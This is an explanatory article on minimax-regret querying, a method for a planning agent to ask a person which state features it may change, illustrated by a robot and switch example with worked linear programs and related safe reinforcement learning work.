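# Minimax-regret querying about which state features an agent may change

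## A task given with only some permissions stated

Minimax-regret querying is a way for an artificial agent to decide what to ask a person before it acts. It suits an agent that has a task and knows how its world works, but has only a partial list of the things the person will let it change. The agent can plan within the permissions it has, and it can also ask the person a short question, chosen by the method, about a few of the missing ones. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presented the method to address side effects, which are changes nobody asked for that an agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal.

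The example is a robot in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. A person tells the robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses the carpet and would dirty it. Another route leads through an open door, d1, into a room where the robot can push a box aside, open a second door, d2, and reach the switch. The boxes may hold something fragile, and only the person knows what is in them. The robot can also walk around all the boxes, but this takes longer and it still has to open d2, which the person may want shut.

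A robot that looks only for the fastest way will cross the carpet, even if the way around is a single step longer. This happens because of how the person stated the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective covering only one aspect of an environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others, so an agent may disrupt a great deal for a tiny gain. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalise breaking it, but the room contains many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to find them all and penalise damage to each.

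The person who gives the order is no better able than the designer to list everything the agent may change. A housekeeping agent told to clean the floors and the sink will also move about, run down its battery, open doors and perhaps scare the cat. The person expects it to move about, but would be upset if it left a door open and the cat got out. Zhang and colleagues observe that people often lack the time, patience or foresight to go through every such side effect, and may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense about cats and vases.

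### The world as a list of features

To plan, the agent needs a model of what its actions do. Zhang and colleagues use a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, T, r, s₀, γ⟩, the standard model for choosing a sequence of actions whose results may be uncertain. S is the set of states, each of which describes the world at one moment, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r gives the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and s₀ is the starting state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. At γ = 1 they count equally.

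"Markov" refers to the assumption that knowing the present state makes the past irrelevant to predicting the next one, as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999. A state therefore has to include everything that matters for what comes next. If a robot's job is to bring coffee, its state must include whether it already has the coffee.

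A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. Its value is the expected total reward that the agent collects by following it from the starting state:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

π is the policy, and E is the average over possible random outcomes. In the switch example, every action has one certain result, so a policy amounts to a route. If the robot loses one point at each time step and γ = 1, the value of a route is minus its number of steps. A four-step route has value −4, which is better than the −9 of a nine-step route.

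In a *factored* Markov decision process, a state is a list of values, one for each variable, or feature, that describes the world. The slides for Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper give an example that begins with the robot at its initial location, door 1 open, and the carpet clean.

States are usually written this way because the description is shorter. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot has six features. Its location and the tidiness of the lab each take one of five values, while the other four features, such as whether there is mail waiting and whether the robot has coffee, are each true or false. There are therefore 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states, and every further true-or-false feature doubles the number. A table of transition probabilities for a single policy, moving counterclockwise around the office, would have 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. Under that policy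 each feature changes independently of the others, so a feature-by-feature description needs only 66 entries.

For the side-effects problem, the factored form also lets a person give permission in terms of features. Most people can say whether the robot may dirty the carpet, but nobody could sensibly say whether it may enter the 217th of 400 states. The form gives "side effect" an exact meaning too. A feature counts as changed in any state where its value differs from its starting value. If the robot opens door d2, walks through and shuts it again, it has still changed d2, because it passed through states in which the door was open.

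### Free, locked and unknown features

The agent in this setting knows its whole Markov decision process: every state, what every action does, and the reward for the task. It is ignorant only of which features the person minds its changing. Zhang and colleagues therefore have it sort the features into three sets:

- *Free* features are those the agent knows it may change. The robot's own location is one, and so is the switch, since the task makes no sense otherwise.
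- *Locked* features are those the agent knows it must never change, such as a priceless vase that the person has warned it about.
- *Unknown* features are those about which nobody has told the agent either way. In the building these are the carpet, the boxes and the doors.

The person sorts the same features into only two sets, free and locked. Each feature unknown to the agent is therefore either free or locked in the person's mind, and the agent can find out which from one answer. With six unknown features, the person could have divided them in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and the agent does not know at the start which is correct.

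The model connects the two divisions by assuming that the agent's knowledge may be incomplete but is never wrong, so any feature the agent lists as free or locked has the same status for the person. The agent can therefore rely on its first two sets, and more information can only shrink the third. People do make mistakes about their own wishes, and a feature list can leave things out, but the basic model ignores both problems. It also treats permission as all-or-nothing, so the three sets can't represent conditions such as letting a box move only a short distance, or letting interior doors stay open as long as the exterior ones stay shut.

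Zhang and colleagues adopt a conservative rule under which the agent treats an unknown feature as locked until it has asked about it. The agent may change a feature only if it knows that the change is acceptable, so it does not take a lack of instructions as permission.

Amodei and colleagues give a reason to favor this rule. They argue that side effects are likely to be negative on average, because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want. For example, a person may well have had a reason for putting the boxes where they are. Under the rule, the agent also doesn't have to estimate how likely the person is to object, as it would if it weighed the risk of ruining a carpet against the steps it could save. However, Amodei and colleagues also note that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The rule makes no exception for such effects, so the robot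 must stay off a carpet that the person was about to throw out, just as it must stay off an heirloom. If the model's assumptions hold, an agent that follows the rule never does forbidden damage, but it loses performance whenever the person would have said yes.

### Five routes to the switch

The size of that loss depends on the alternatives, as a version of the switch example with numbers shows. Let c stand for the carpet, b1 and b2 for the two boxes that the robot might push aside, and d2 for the closed door. The example leaves out door d1 because it is already open and the robot has no reason to shut it on any route.

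| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | c | −4 |
| Push box b1 aside, open door d2 | b1, d2 | −6 |
| Push box b2 aside, open door d2 | b2, d2 | −7 |
| Walk around the boxes, open door d2 | d2 | −9 |
| Take the long way around | none | −15 |

The first four routes and their ranking come from the 2018 paper, which gives no values for them. The values here are illustrative, and the fifth route is an addition. Each of the original four changes something the robot has not been given permission to change, so the conservative rule forbids them all at the start. The fifth, the long way around (value −15), touches no carpet, box or closed door, which gives the robot a safe policy before it asks anything.

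The building also contains a third box, b3, and a third door, d3, which is shut. Both are unknown features, like the carpet. But no good route involves them, so the robot has nothing to gain by moving b3 or opening d3, whatever the person turns out to allow.

Suppose the robot never asks. Under the conservative rule, it takes the long way, which is fifteen steps. If the person did not mind about the carpet, eleven of those steps were unnecessary, and the person may be surprised at how long the robot takes. Zhang and colleagues give this needless detour as the first of two reasons for asking. The second arises if the fifth route is unavailable, because the robot then has no permitted way to reach the switch. It could stand still and change nothing, but the switch would stay on.

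Zhang and colleagues reject the simplest remedy, asking about everything, as "unbearably tedious to the user". A building may have hundreds of objects, most of them as irrelevant as b3. In the main part of the 2018 paper, the agent may instead ask the person a single question about at most k features of its choosing, and the person answers for each feature separately. The slides show a case with k = 2, in which the robot asks about moving box 1 or box 2 and learns that it may move box 1 but not box 2.

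In the five-route version of the building, that question would waste the person's attention. Both box routes also go through d2, and the robot would still know nothing about d2, so it would take the long way around whatever the answer. Six unknown features allow fifteen two-feature questions, and several of them are useless in this way. The others differ in how much they could save and under which answers. The method compares questions by regret, the amount the agent could lose by asking one question when another would have served it better.

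### From the side-effects problem to two papers

Amodei and colleagues had made side effects one of five practical research problems in AI safety. Most of the remedies they sketched change the agent's objective. One is to penalise changes to the environment, but they noted that an agent penalised for any departure from the initial state will also resist changes caused by nature or other people. The Michigan method also measures change from the initial state, but avoids this problem by assuming that features change only when the agent changes them. The larger difference is that its agent can consult the person, whereas an agent with a fixed penalty has to treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike.

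Singh (2017) presented an early version of the work, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, as a talk on 9 December 2017 at the NeurIPS workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, whose themes included how a system should act on an incomplete task specification. The following July, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) presented a three-page summary, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, at a conference on autonomous agents in Stockholm. The full paper appeared the same year in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Its method of choosing a question assumes that the agent already has a safe policy, however poor, and is looking for a better one.

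That starting point excludes a robot that starts with no permitted way to the switch. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers this case, using a slightly altered drawing of the same building. The three sets of features and the conservative rule are the same as before, but the robot now asks about one feature at a time, hearing each answer before asking again, until it either has a safe policy or can prove that none exists. Unlike the 2018 agent, it has an estimate for each unknown feature of how likely the person is to call it free, and it tries to minimize the expected number of questions. The 2020 paper counts a policy as safe only if it also reaches the goal, so the robot cannot satisfy the rule by standing still.

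The later paper thus deals with the earlier stage, in which the robot asks questions to find a safe policy. If it may still ask more after finding one, it can use the 2018 method to look for a better policy.

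## Planning within the permissions already known

Before the agent asks anything, it needs to find the best policy that changes only free features, which Zhang and colleagues call the *safely-optimal policy*. In the five-route building, a reader can find this policy by crossing out four rows of the table. A real building has far too many routes to list, so their agent uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same numbers.

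### Counting visits

Each unknown is an *occupancy measure* x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. If γ = 1 and actions are deterministic, a route that passes through a state once has an occupancy of 1 for the action it takes there and 0 for the other actions in that state. At γ = 0.9, the first action on the route counts as 1, the second as 0.9 and the third as 0.81. When outcomes are random, occupancies are averages. For example, if the robot goes down a corridor in three runs out of ten, that step has an occupancy of 0.3 at γ = 1.

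Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding up gives the value of the policy. The four-step route across the carpet has four occupancies of 1, each with a reward of −1, so its value is −4. The 2018 linear program looks for the occupancies that make this total as large as possible:

maximize Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to two constraints:

- *Flow conservation.* For every state s′, Σₐ′ x(s′, a′) = γ · Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀).
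- *Zero occupancy.* x(s, a) = 0 for every action a, in every state s where at least one locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 when s′ is the starting state s₀ and 0 otherwise. Occupancies also cannot be negative, a constraint the 2018 paper does not state.

The left side of the flow conservation constraint is how often the agent acts in s′, which must equal how often it arrives there, discounted by one step, plus 1 if the run begins there. Without this constraint, a solver could assign a large occupancy to a rewarding state that the agent cannot reach.

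The zero-occupancy constraint encodes the person's permissions. Any state it covers is called *barred* here. Changing one feature without permission is enough to bar a state, so a single new permission can still leave most states barred. Suppose each of the building's six unknown features had only two possible values. At the start, the robot could use only one of their 64 combinations. Permission to open d2 would raise that to two, but the combination with d2 open and b1 moved would remain barred.

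Once a solver has the occupancies, the agent can read the policy off them. In each state it takes an action with probability equal to that action's share of the state's total occupancy:

π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

If turning left has an occupancy of 0.3 and turning right 0.1, the agent turns left three-quarters of the time. The formula is undefined in states whose total occupancy is zero, but the agent never reaches them, so any action is acceptable there. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this last point for a similar program.

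Linear safety constraints leave the possible occupancies in a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a related problem. Each further permission removes constraints, so the region cannot shrink and the best value inside it cannot fall.

### A carpet worked by hand

The robot stands in front of a carpet, with the switch on the far side. It can step on the carpet, which has a reward of −1 and leaves the carpet dirty, or go round, which has a reward of −3 and leaves it clean. On the far side it has one action, *stop*, which ends the run and has a reward of 0. Let γ = 1. There are four occupancies:

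| Occupancy | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | start, carpet clean | step on the carpet | −1 |
| q | start, carpet clean | go round | −3 |
| u | far side, carpet dirty | stop | 0 |
| v | far side, carpet clean | stop | 0 |

Flow conservation gives three equations. The robot begins at the start once, so p + q = 1. It arrives on the far side with a dirty carpet as often as it steps on the carpet, so u = p, and likewise v = q. The total to maximize is −p − 3q.

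If the carpet is free, the best solution is p = 1 and q = 0, with value −1. If the carpet is unknown, the zero-occupancy constraint sets u = 0. Since u = p, this leaves p = 0 and q = 1, with value −3. If the robot asks and the person says yes, the constraint is removed and the value returns to −1.

The constraint is on a state, but the robot makes its choice one step earlier, and flow conservation links the two. The far side needs a *stop* action, even though nothing happens there, because without it the program would have no u to set to zero.

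The robot could instead stand on the far side forever. This works at γ = 0.9, where its occupancy there would be 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, but at γ = 1 the sum is infinite and the linear program no longer works. The method in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), which plans for tasks written in temporal logic, sorts the states beforehand to keep such loops out of its linear program.

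### What counts as a change

The zero-occupancy constraint applies at every step of a run, so closing a door after opening it does not undo the violation. The size of a change makes no difference, since nudging a box and carrying it to another floor both give its position a new value. The 2018 paper also treats the current time as a state feature, which has to be free because no policy can keep a clock at its initial value.

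For doors, the definition is often stricter than the person's wishes, since many people would let a robot open a door if it closed the door afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call such a feature *revertible*, meaning the agent may change it as long as it is back at its initial value when the run ends. To allow this, the linear program only has to bar fewer states. If d2 is revertible, the states with d2 open are barred only at the final time step.

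In the switch example, suppose that closing d2 behind it takes the robot one extra step. The route through d2 alone then has a value of −10, compared with −9 if the robot may leave the door open and −15 if it may not open it at all. Permission to open the door and close it again therefore provides almost all the gain, and it also affects which question is most worth asking. But the door would still be open for a while, and a cat could get through, so the person has to mean that it may be open in the meantime.

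The program can handle any other rule that amounts to a list of forbidden states. If interior doors may stay open as long as the exterior door d3 is shut, the forbidden states are those in which both d2 and d3 are open. If a box may move up to one metre, the forbidden states are those in which it is more than a metre from where it started. A rule that depends on history, such as a limit on how long a door has been open, first requires adding a state feature that records that history.

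When permission can depend on particular values and combinations, it is hard to find out which rule the person has in mind, because the agent may have to consider every relevant combination. In the worst case, there are as many combinations as states. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent could simplify by erring on the side of caution, for example by treating a door as revertible even if the person would sometimes let it stay open. The agent then closes some doors unnecessarily, but it never leaves one open against the person's wishes.

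### When actions sometimes slip

In the switch example actions never go wrong. If they can, the zero-occupancy constraint may rule out every plan.

Suppose the robot slips onto the carpet one time in twenty when it goes round. The occupancy of the dirty-carpet state is now u = p + 0.05q. Requiring u = 0 forces both p and q to be zero, but the robot has to act at the start, so p + q = 1. The program therefore has no solution. Yet most people would accept the small risk, and the robot cannot get to the switch without it.

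In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues briefly suggest fixing this by replacing the zero with an upper limit on the occupancy of unsafe states, though their own agent keeps the zero. That paper's version of the program also requires the agent to reach its goal. It has a separate constraint for each locked or unknown feature, so a designer could set a tighter limit for a priceless vase than for a carpet.

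The limit on u is meant for accidents, but it also leaves room for deliberate shortcuts. Suppose u can be at most 0.1. Going round every time uses only 0.05 of this, so the program uses the rest to raise the value from −3 to about −2.89, by setting p = 1/19 and q = 18/19. The robot then walks straight across the carpet on purpose about one time in nineteen. To allow for slips and nothing more, a designer would have to set the limit at exactly 0.05, the lowest risk that any plan can achieve.

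Occupancy also differs from the probability of damage, because the carpet stays dirty and every later step adds to the occupancy. At γ = 1, a robot that dirties the carpet with ten steps left adds 10, and one that does so with one step left adds 1. A limit of 0.1 therefore allows a 1 per cent chance of the early accident but a 10 per cent chance of the late one, although the carpet ends up equally dirty.

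### Deleting actions, penalising changes and approximating

Zhang and colleagues mention two other ways to put the permissions into the planning problem. The agent can remove unsafe actions from its model, or it can subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever it enters an unsafe state.

Deletion gives the same result as the zero-occupancy constraint if the agent removes every action that has any chance of leading to a barred state, bars any state left with no actions, and repeats until there is nothing more to remove. What remains is an ordinary planning problem that any standard method can solve. In the slippery version of the carpet example, deletion removes both of the robot's actions and leaves it with no permitted plan, as the linear program does.

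A penalty works only if it is large enough, and how large depends on the alternatives. In the switch example, crossing the carpet saves eleven steps over the long way around. With a penalty of 10, the carpet route is worth −14 and the long way −15, so the robot crosses the carpet. Any penalty above 11 sends it the long way. But if the long way is closed and the robot must reach the switch, it will take a forbidden route however large the penalty is. The linear program would then have no solution, so the agent would know that it cannot reach the switch within the permissions it has.

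Penalties do handle slips better. The robot that slips one time in twenty would go round the carpet under any penalty above about 2.1. But a penalty also lets the robot risk damage in exchange for a shorter route. With a penalty of 100 points, it will accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of ruining the carpet to save more than one step.

The linear program's main weakness is its size, because it needs one variable for every state-action pair. A 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, each clean or dirty, has 36 × 2¹⁰ = 36,864 states even without the switch. Barred states have no occupancy, so the solver can drop them. With every carpet barred, only the 36 locations are left. The agent's first plan is therefore the easiest to compute, since it has the fewest permissions then. To choose a question, the agent has to solve larger programs to work out what it would do if the person allowed more.

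For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues suggest approximate linear programs or constrained policy optimization, which improves a policy step by step while trying to keep its expected penalty under a limit. They warn that these methods may lose the guarantee of safety, of the best value, or both. An approximate plan for a hypothetical set of permissions can lead the robot to ask a less useful question, but the robot never carries that plan out. Using an approximate method for the plan it does carry out could put it on the carpet. A designer can therefore save computing time by using approximate methods to choose questions, and keep an exact method, or at least one that guarantees safety, for the final policy.

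### Learning the dynamics without breaking the rules

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually makes the opposite assumptions to the two Michigan papers. The designer specifies what counts as unsafe, and the agent has to discover some or all of the dynamics by trial and error.

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) cites the querying work and uses the same kind of factored model, but adds a cost to each action and a ceiling on the expected total cost. If every step in a barred state has a cost of 1 and the ceiling is 0, this becomes the zero-occupancy constraint. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and must not exceed the ceiling even while it learns them.

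To make that possible, they assume that an expert supplies a small model of the features that matter for safety. These are the features that the cost depends on, directly or through other features. For a robot arm that might overheat, the model could track how often the motor has run in the last hour and leave out the arm's target. The saving would be smaller in the switch example. Whether the carpet gets dirty depends on where the robot is, which depends on which doors are open and where the boxes stand, so almost everything except the switch would stay in. In one of their own tests, a walk along a cliff edge on a 4 × 6 grid, they can leave nothing out because the cost depends on both coordinates.

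The agent can compute a cautious policy from the small model. This policy always respects the ceiling, but it ignores features that affect only the reward. The agent can also compute a more ambitious policy from its own data, using the most favourable probabilities the data allow, but this policy can exceed the ceiling. Simão and colleagues give an example in which the agent reaches a state with probability p, and the rewarding action there has a cost of 1. Under a ceiling of 0.1, the agent should take that action with probability 0.1/p, which is about 0.111 if p is really 0.9. An agent whose data still allow p = 0.8 would choose 0.125, for an expected cost of 0.1125, which is above the ceiling.

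*AlwaysSafe* therefore uses the ambitious policy only if it stays under the ceiling for every set of probabilities consistent with the data. A refined version tightens the ceiling in its calculations until the ambitious policy passes this test. In tests on three small problems, averaged over 100 runs, the algorithm stayed within the ceiling throughout, while an earlier optimistic algorithm exceeded it for hundreds of episodes in the cliff problem. In the two problems where the small model left something out, only the refined version stayed safe and reached the best possible value.

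This approach relies on linear programs, so it has the same trouble with size. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) replaces them with a *shield*, which restricts the agent's actions. It also assumes known safety dynamics, but it limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so early and late accidents count the same. The agent first computes the lowest achievable probability of an accident from each state. It then carries a risk allowance from state to state. It can take an action only if the allowances for the possible next states average no more than the current allowance and each is at least that state's minimum. In the slippery carpet example, the minimum at the start is 0.05. With an allowance of 0.1, the robot may again step on the carpet deliberately one time in nineteen.

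The shield kept the agent within its risk limit throughout training in every test. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the shield's model had more than 100,000 states, even without the coins. Constrained policy optimization, one of the approximate methods that Zhang and colleagues mentioned, seemed to learn the safety limit too, but it did not earn the best reward in some of the tests. The shielded agent usually learned a little more slowly than an agent with no safety limit.

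Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call their assumption of known safety dynamics strong, and later work tries to relax it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors in probabilities estimated from experience undermine the guarantee of a shield built on them. Its method instead learns, for each safety-relevant probability, a range that contains the true value with high confidence. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and it updates its model, shield and policy together as it learns.

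Model-free methods do not use an explicit model of the dynamics. In *ProSh* (2025), the agent learns a backup critic, a function that estimates risk directly from experience. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. The switch example is deterministic, but relying on the estimate would still be a problem there, because a robot that has not yet learned what dirties a carpet may have to dirty one to find out.

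## Which unknown features are worth asking about

To work out what it would do with permissions it does not have yet, the agent can treat some of the unknown features as free, solve the same linear program, and check which of them the resulting policy changes. Doing this for every way the person might have divided the unknown features would give it every plan that any answer could lead to. The building with the switch has 64 such divisions, but they produce only the five routes in the table, and these routes change only four of the six unknown features.

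Zhang and colleagues call a policy *dominating* if it is safely optimal under at least one division. The idea comes from research on agents that know what they may do but are unsure of their rewards. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) defines a nondominated policy as one that is optimal for at least one reward function that might be correct. Zhang and colleagues' robot knows its rewards but not all of its permissions, so the permissions take the place of the uncertain reward function.

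### Dominating policies and relevant features

Let U be the set of unknown features. For any subset L of U, let Π(L) be the set of policies that change no feature in L and no feature that the agent already knows to be locked. The set of dominating policies is then

Γ = { argmax V(π) over π in Π(L) : L ⊆ U }

For each subset L of the unknown features U, Γ contains the best policy when the features in L are locked and the rest of U are free. The relevant features of a policy π, written rel(π), are the unknown features it changes. A feature is relevant overall if it belongs to rel(π) for at least one π in Γ.

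In the switch example, the carpet route is best in the 32 of 64 divisions where the carpet is free. If the carpet and door d2 are both locked (16 divisions), the long way around is best. In the remaining 16 divisions, the carpet is locked and d2 is free. Pushing b1 aside is best in the eight where b1 is free, and pushing b2 aside is best in the four where b1 is locked and b2 is free. Walking around the boxes is best in the last four. The relevant features are therefore c, b1, b2 and d2, but not b3 or d3.

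An answer about an irrelevant feature can never improve the robot's plan. Suppose b3 is irrelevant and the robot asks about it. Let L be the set of features that the robot must leave alone given what it has learned so far, including b3. If the person says that b3 is locked, L and the plan stay the same. If the person says that b3 is free, the robot removes b3 from L and solves again. The new best policy is a dominating policy, and no dominating policy changes b3, so the robot was already allowed to follow that policy before asking.

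The same holds when the robot has no safe policy to begin with. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, a robot has four unknown features and two routes to a switch. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, the lower route changes features 1 and 3, and neither changes feature 4. Asking about feature 4 therefore doesn't help the robot find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

The argument assumes, as most of the 2018 paper does, that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about any other. If the robot knew that the person treats all boxes alike, an answer about b3 would also settle b1 and b2.

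Relevance also changes as the agent learns more. Once the person has said yes to the carpet, no other feature is relevant, because no other route is as quick. If the person says no to door d2, both boxes become irrelevant because both box routes go through it, and the carpet is the only feature left to ask about.

### Building the list without trying every division

Applying the definition directly would take 64 linear programs for this small building, and every further unknown feature would double the number. The algorithm DomPolicies, from the 2018 paper, usually needs far fewer because it only ever locks features that some earlier solution has changed. It works as follows:

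1. Start with an empty list of relevant features. Lock none of the unknown features and solve for the best policy.
2. Add to the list every unknown feature that this policy changes.
3. Take the smallest subset of the list that has not come up yet, lock it, and solve again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every subset of the list has come up.

In step 3, every unknown feature outside the locked subset counts as free, including features not on the list. The robot can therefore move b3 in all of these hypothetical plans, and b3 stays off the list only because moving it never helps. The three-page summary by Zhang and colleagues describes the step slightly differently, with only the listed features outside the locked subset free. Taken literally, that would stop the search at once, because the list starts empty. Nothing would be free, and the first solution would be the long way around, which adds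 no features.

Even so, a list of four features has 16 subsets. A pruning rule lets the search skip many of them. Each time the search solves with a set L locked, it stores the pair (L, R), where R is the set of unknown features that the solution changes. Before it solves for a new set S, it looks for a stored pair that meets two conditions:

L ⊆ S and S ∩ R = ∅

If it finds one, it skips S. The first condition means that S locks every feature L locked, and perhaps more. The second means that the old solution changes none of the extra locked features. The old solution was the best policy under the looser restrictions and is still allowed under the tighter ones, so it must still be the best.

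If no policy exists with L locked, the search stores (L, ∅), the same pair it stores for a policy that changes no unknown feature. The pair has the same effect in both cases, because locking more unknown features cannot make an impossible task possible or affect a policy that changes none of them.

Here is the whole search on the switch example:

| Locked | Best route | Value | Stored pair (L, R) | Other subsets this pair rules out |
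|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | across the carpet | −4 | (∅, {c}) | the seven other subsets without c |
| {c} | push b1 aside, open d2 | −6 | ({c}, {b1, d2}) | {c, b2} |
| {c, b1} | push b2 aside, open d2 | −7 | ({c, b1}, {b2, d2}) | none |
| {c, d2} | long way around | −15 | ({c, d2}, ∅) | {c, b1, d2}, {c, b2, d2}, {c, b1, b2, d2} |
| {c, b1, b2} | walk around the boxes, open d2 | −9 | ({c, b1, b2}, {d2}) | none |

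The first solution puts the carpet on the list, so the search locks the carpet next. The new solution adds b1 and d2. The search can now skip {b1}, {d2} and {b1, d2}, because the robot would cross the carpet in each case. Locking both the carpet and b1 adds b2, which completes the list. The search finds all five routes in five solves, and the pruning rule eliminates the other 11 of the 16 subsets. Zhang and colleagues also report pruning 11 of 16 for their version of the building. The search never locks b3 or d3 because they never get onto the list.

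With four relevant features, the robot has six two-feature questions left to compare, down from fifteen. One of the six, the question about both boxes, is still useless. Relevance is tested one feature at a time, and b1 passes because the best plan moves it in at least one division. The stored pairs show the dependency that this test misses, because every R that contains a box also contains d2. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent able to ask several questions in turn could use such dependencies, and ask about the boxes only after hearing that it may open the door.

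### Why the search misses nothing

Every policy that DomPolicies returns is dominating, because the search found it as the best policy for some locked set. Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper establishes the harder half, that the search returns all of them. Zhang and colleagues argue by contradiction, but the reasoning also works directly:

1. Take any dominating policy π. By definition, it is the best policy with some set L of unknown features locked.
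2. Split L into A, the features that are on the finished list, and B, the features that are not.
3. A is a subset of the list, so it came up during the search. The search therefore holds the best policy with A locked, whether it solved for A or skipped it. Call this policy π′.
4. π′ changes nothing in B. If it did, the search would have put that feature on the list.
5. π′ therefore leaves all of L alone. It was the best policy with only A locked, so it is also the best with L locked, and π = π′.

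For example, let L be the carpet and box b3, so that A contains the carpet and B contains b3. With the carpet locked, the search found the route that pushes b1 aside. That route does not touch b3, so it is still the best route if b3 is locked too.

The fifth step assumes that each locked set has a single best policy, and the published proof does not address ties. If two policies are equally good, the solver returns one of them, and the argument proves only that the search has found some permitted policy as good as π. That is enough for choosing a question, which depends only on how well the agent could do after each answer. However, the list of relevant features can then depend on which policy the solver returns.

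Suppose the building had a second carpet, e, and the robot could reach the switch in four steps either over c alone or over both c and e. If the solver returns the route over c alone, e is left off the list. If it returns the other route, e is included, although permission to dirty it wouldn't help the robot. Such ties are likely in Zhang and colleagues' test grid, where walking on a carpet carries no penalty and a route over an extra one can therefore be equally good. Their slides say the search finds all the relevant features and only those, but this is guaranteed only if there are no ties. A designer can shorten the list by having the solver prefer, among equally good policies, one that changes fewer unknown features.

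### What the search costs

With r relevant features, DomPolicies may have to solve up to 2ʳ linear programs. The actual number depends on the layout of the world. Zhang and colleagues describe two layouts with n carpets in which DomPolicies solves only n + 1.

In a *fork*, the robot can choose among n routes, each crossing one carpet and each a little worse than the one before. With nothing locked, the robot takes the route over the first carpet. Locking that carpet moves it to the route over the second, and so on until every carpet is locked and the robot takes a clean route. In a *chain*, the best route crosses all n carpets. Locking any one of them sends the robot to the clean route, which changes nothing, so the search never has to lock two carpets at once. With ten carpets, either layout takes 11 solves, compared with 1,024 for solving every subset. In another of the paper's layouts,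 with three carpets, the search solves for four of the eight subsets.

The worst case arises when the carpets don't affect one another. For example, a corridor might have ten carpets, each of which the robot can avoid by taking one extra step. Whichever carpets are locked, the best plan is to step around those and walk over the rest. Locking one more carpet always changes the plan, so the pruning rule never applies and the search solves all 1,024 programs. A cleverer search could not list the dominating policies any faster, because there are 1,024 different ones.

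Regan and Boutilier found the same growth in their problem. They generated random decision processes with 64 states and varied the number of dimensions in which the reward was uncertain. The average number of nondominated policies rose from about two with two uncertain dimensions to more than 6,000 with eight, where finding them took over 22 hours on average. The number of states mattered much less. When they kept the uncertainty small and increased the number of states from 4 to 64, the average number of policies rose only from about 3.5 to about 11.

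The number of relevant features therefore matters most for the robot, and Zhang and colleagues found that it could be considerably smaller than the number of unknown features in their tests. But 2ʳ counts only the solves, and irrelevant features make each solve larger. Since b3 and d3 are free in every hypothetical plan, the program has to include the states in which the robot has moved b3 or opened d3. A hundred more objects like b3 would add no solves but would make each one too large for an exact solver. The first solve is the largest because it locks none of the unknown features.

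### Shortcuts

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the computation. One is to ignore policies that change more than k unknown features, because an agent that can ask about only k features can gain permission to change at most k. In the corridor with ten carpets and k = 2, this leaves 56 of the 1,024 dominating policies.

The paper covers this idea in half a sentence, but a simple version of it can miss a valid route. In the switch example with k = 1 and the carpet locked, the solver returns the route that pushes b1 aside and opens d2, which changes one feature too many. If the search discarded this route together with its features, the list would contain only the carpet, and the search would stop without finding the nine-step route that needs only d2. The search can avoid this by barring, within the planning problem, every state in which more than k unknown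 features differ from their starting values. With the carpet locked, the solver then goes straight to the nine-step route, and the whole search takes three solves instead of five. The state would also need to record which features have already changed, because the agent could otherwise get around the limit by opening one door, shutting it and then opening another.

Grouping features that are certain to share an answer also shortens the search. If the person treats all boxes alike, one feature can replace b1, b2 and b3. The robot can then safely ignore the route that pushes b2 aside, because whenever it may move b2 it may also move b1, which is quicker. Three relevant features remain, and four solves find the four remaining routes.

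The agent can also stop searching for dominating policies before it has found them all. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, where a complete search can take a lot of computation. They let the search run for five seconds and chose the next feature to ask about from what it had found.

Because DomPolicies tries small locked sets first, the plans it finds early suit a person who allows nearly everything. After two solves in the switch example, the robot would know the carpet route and the route that pushes b1 aside. It would not yet know that d2 is useful without b1, even though a person who wants to protect the contents of the boxes may well not mind an open door.

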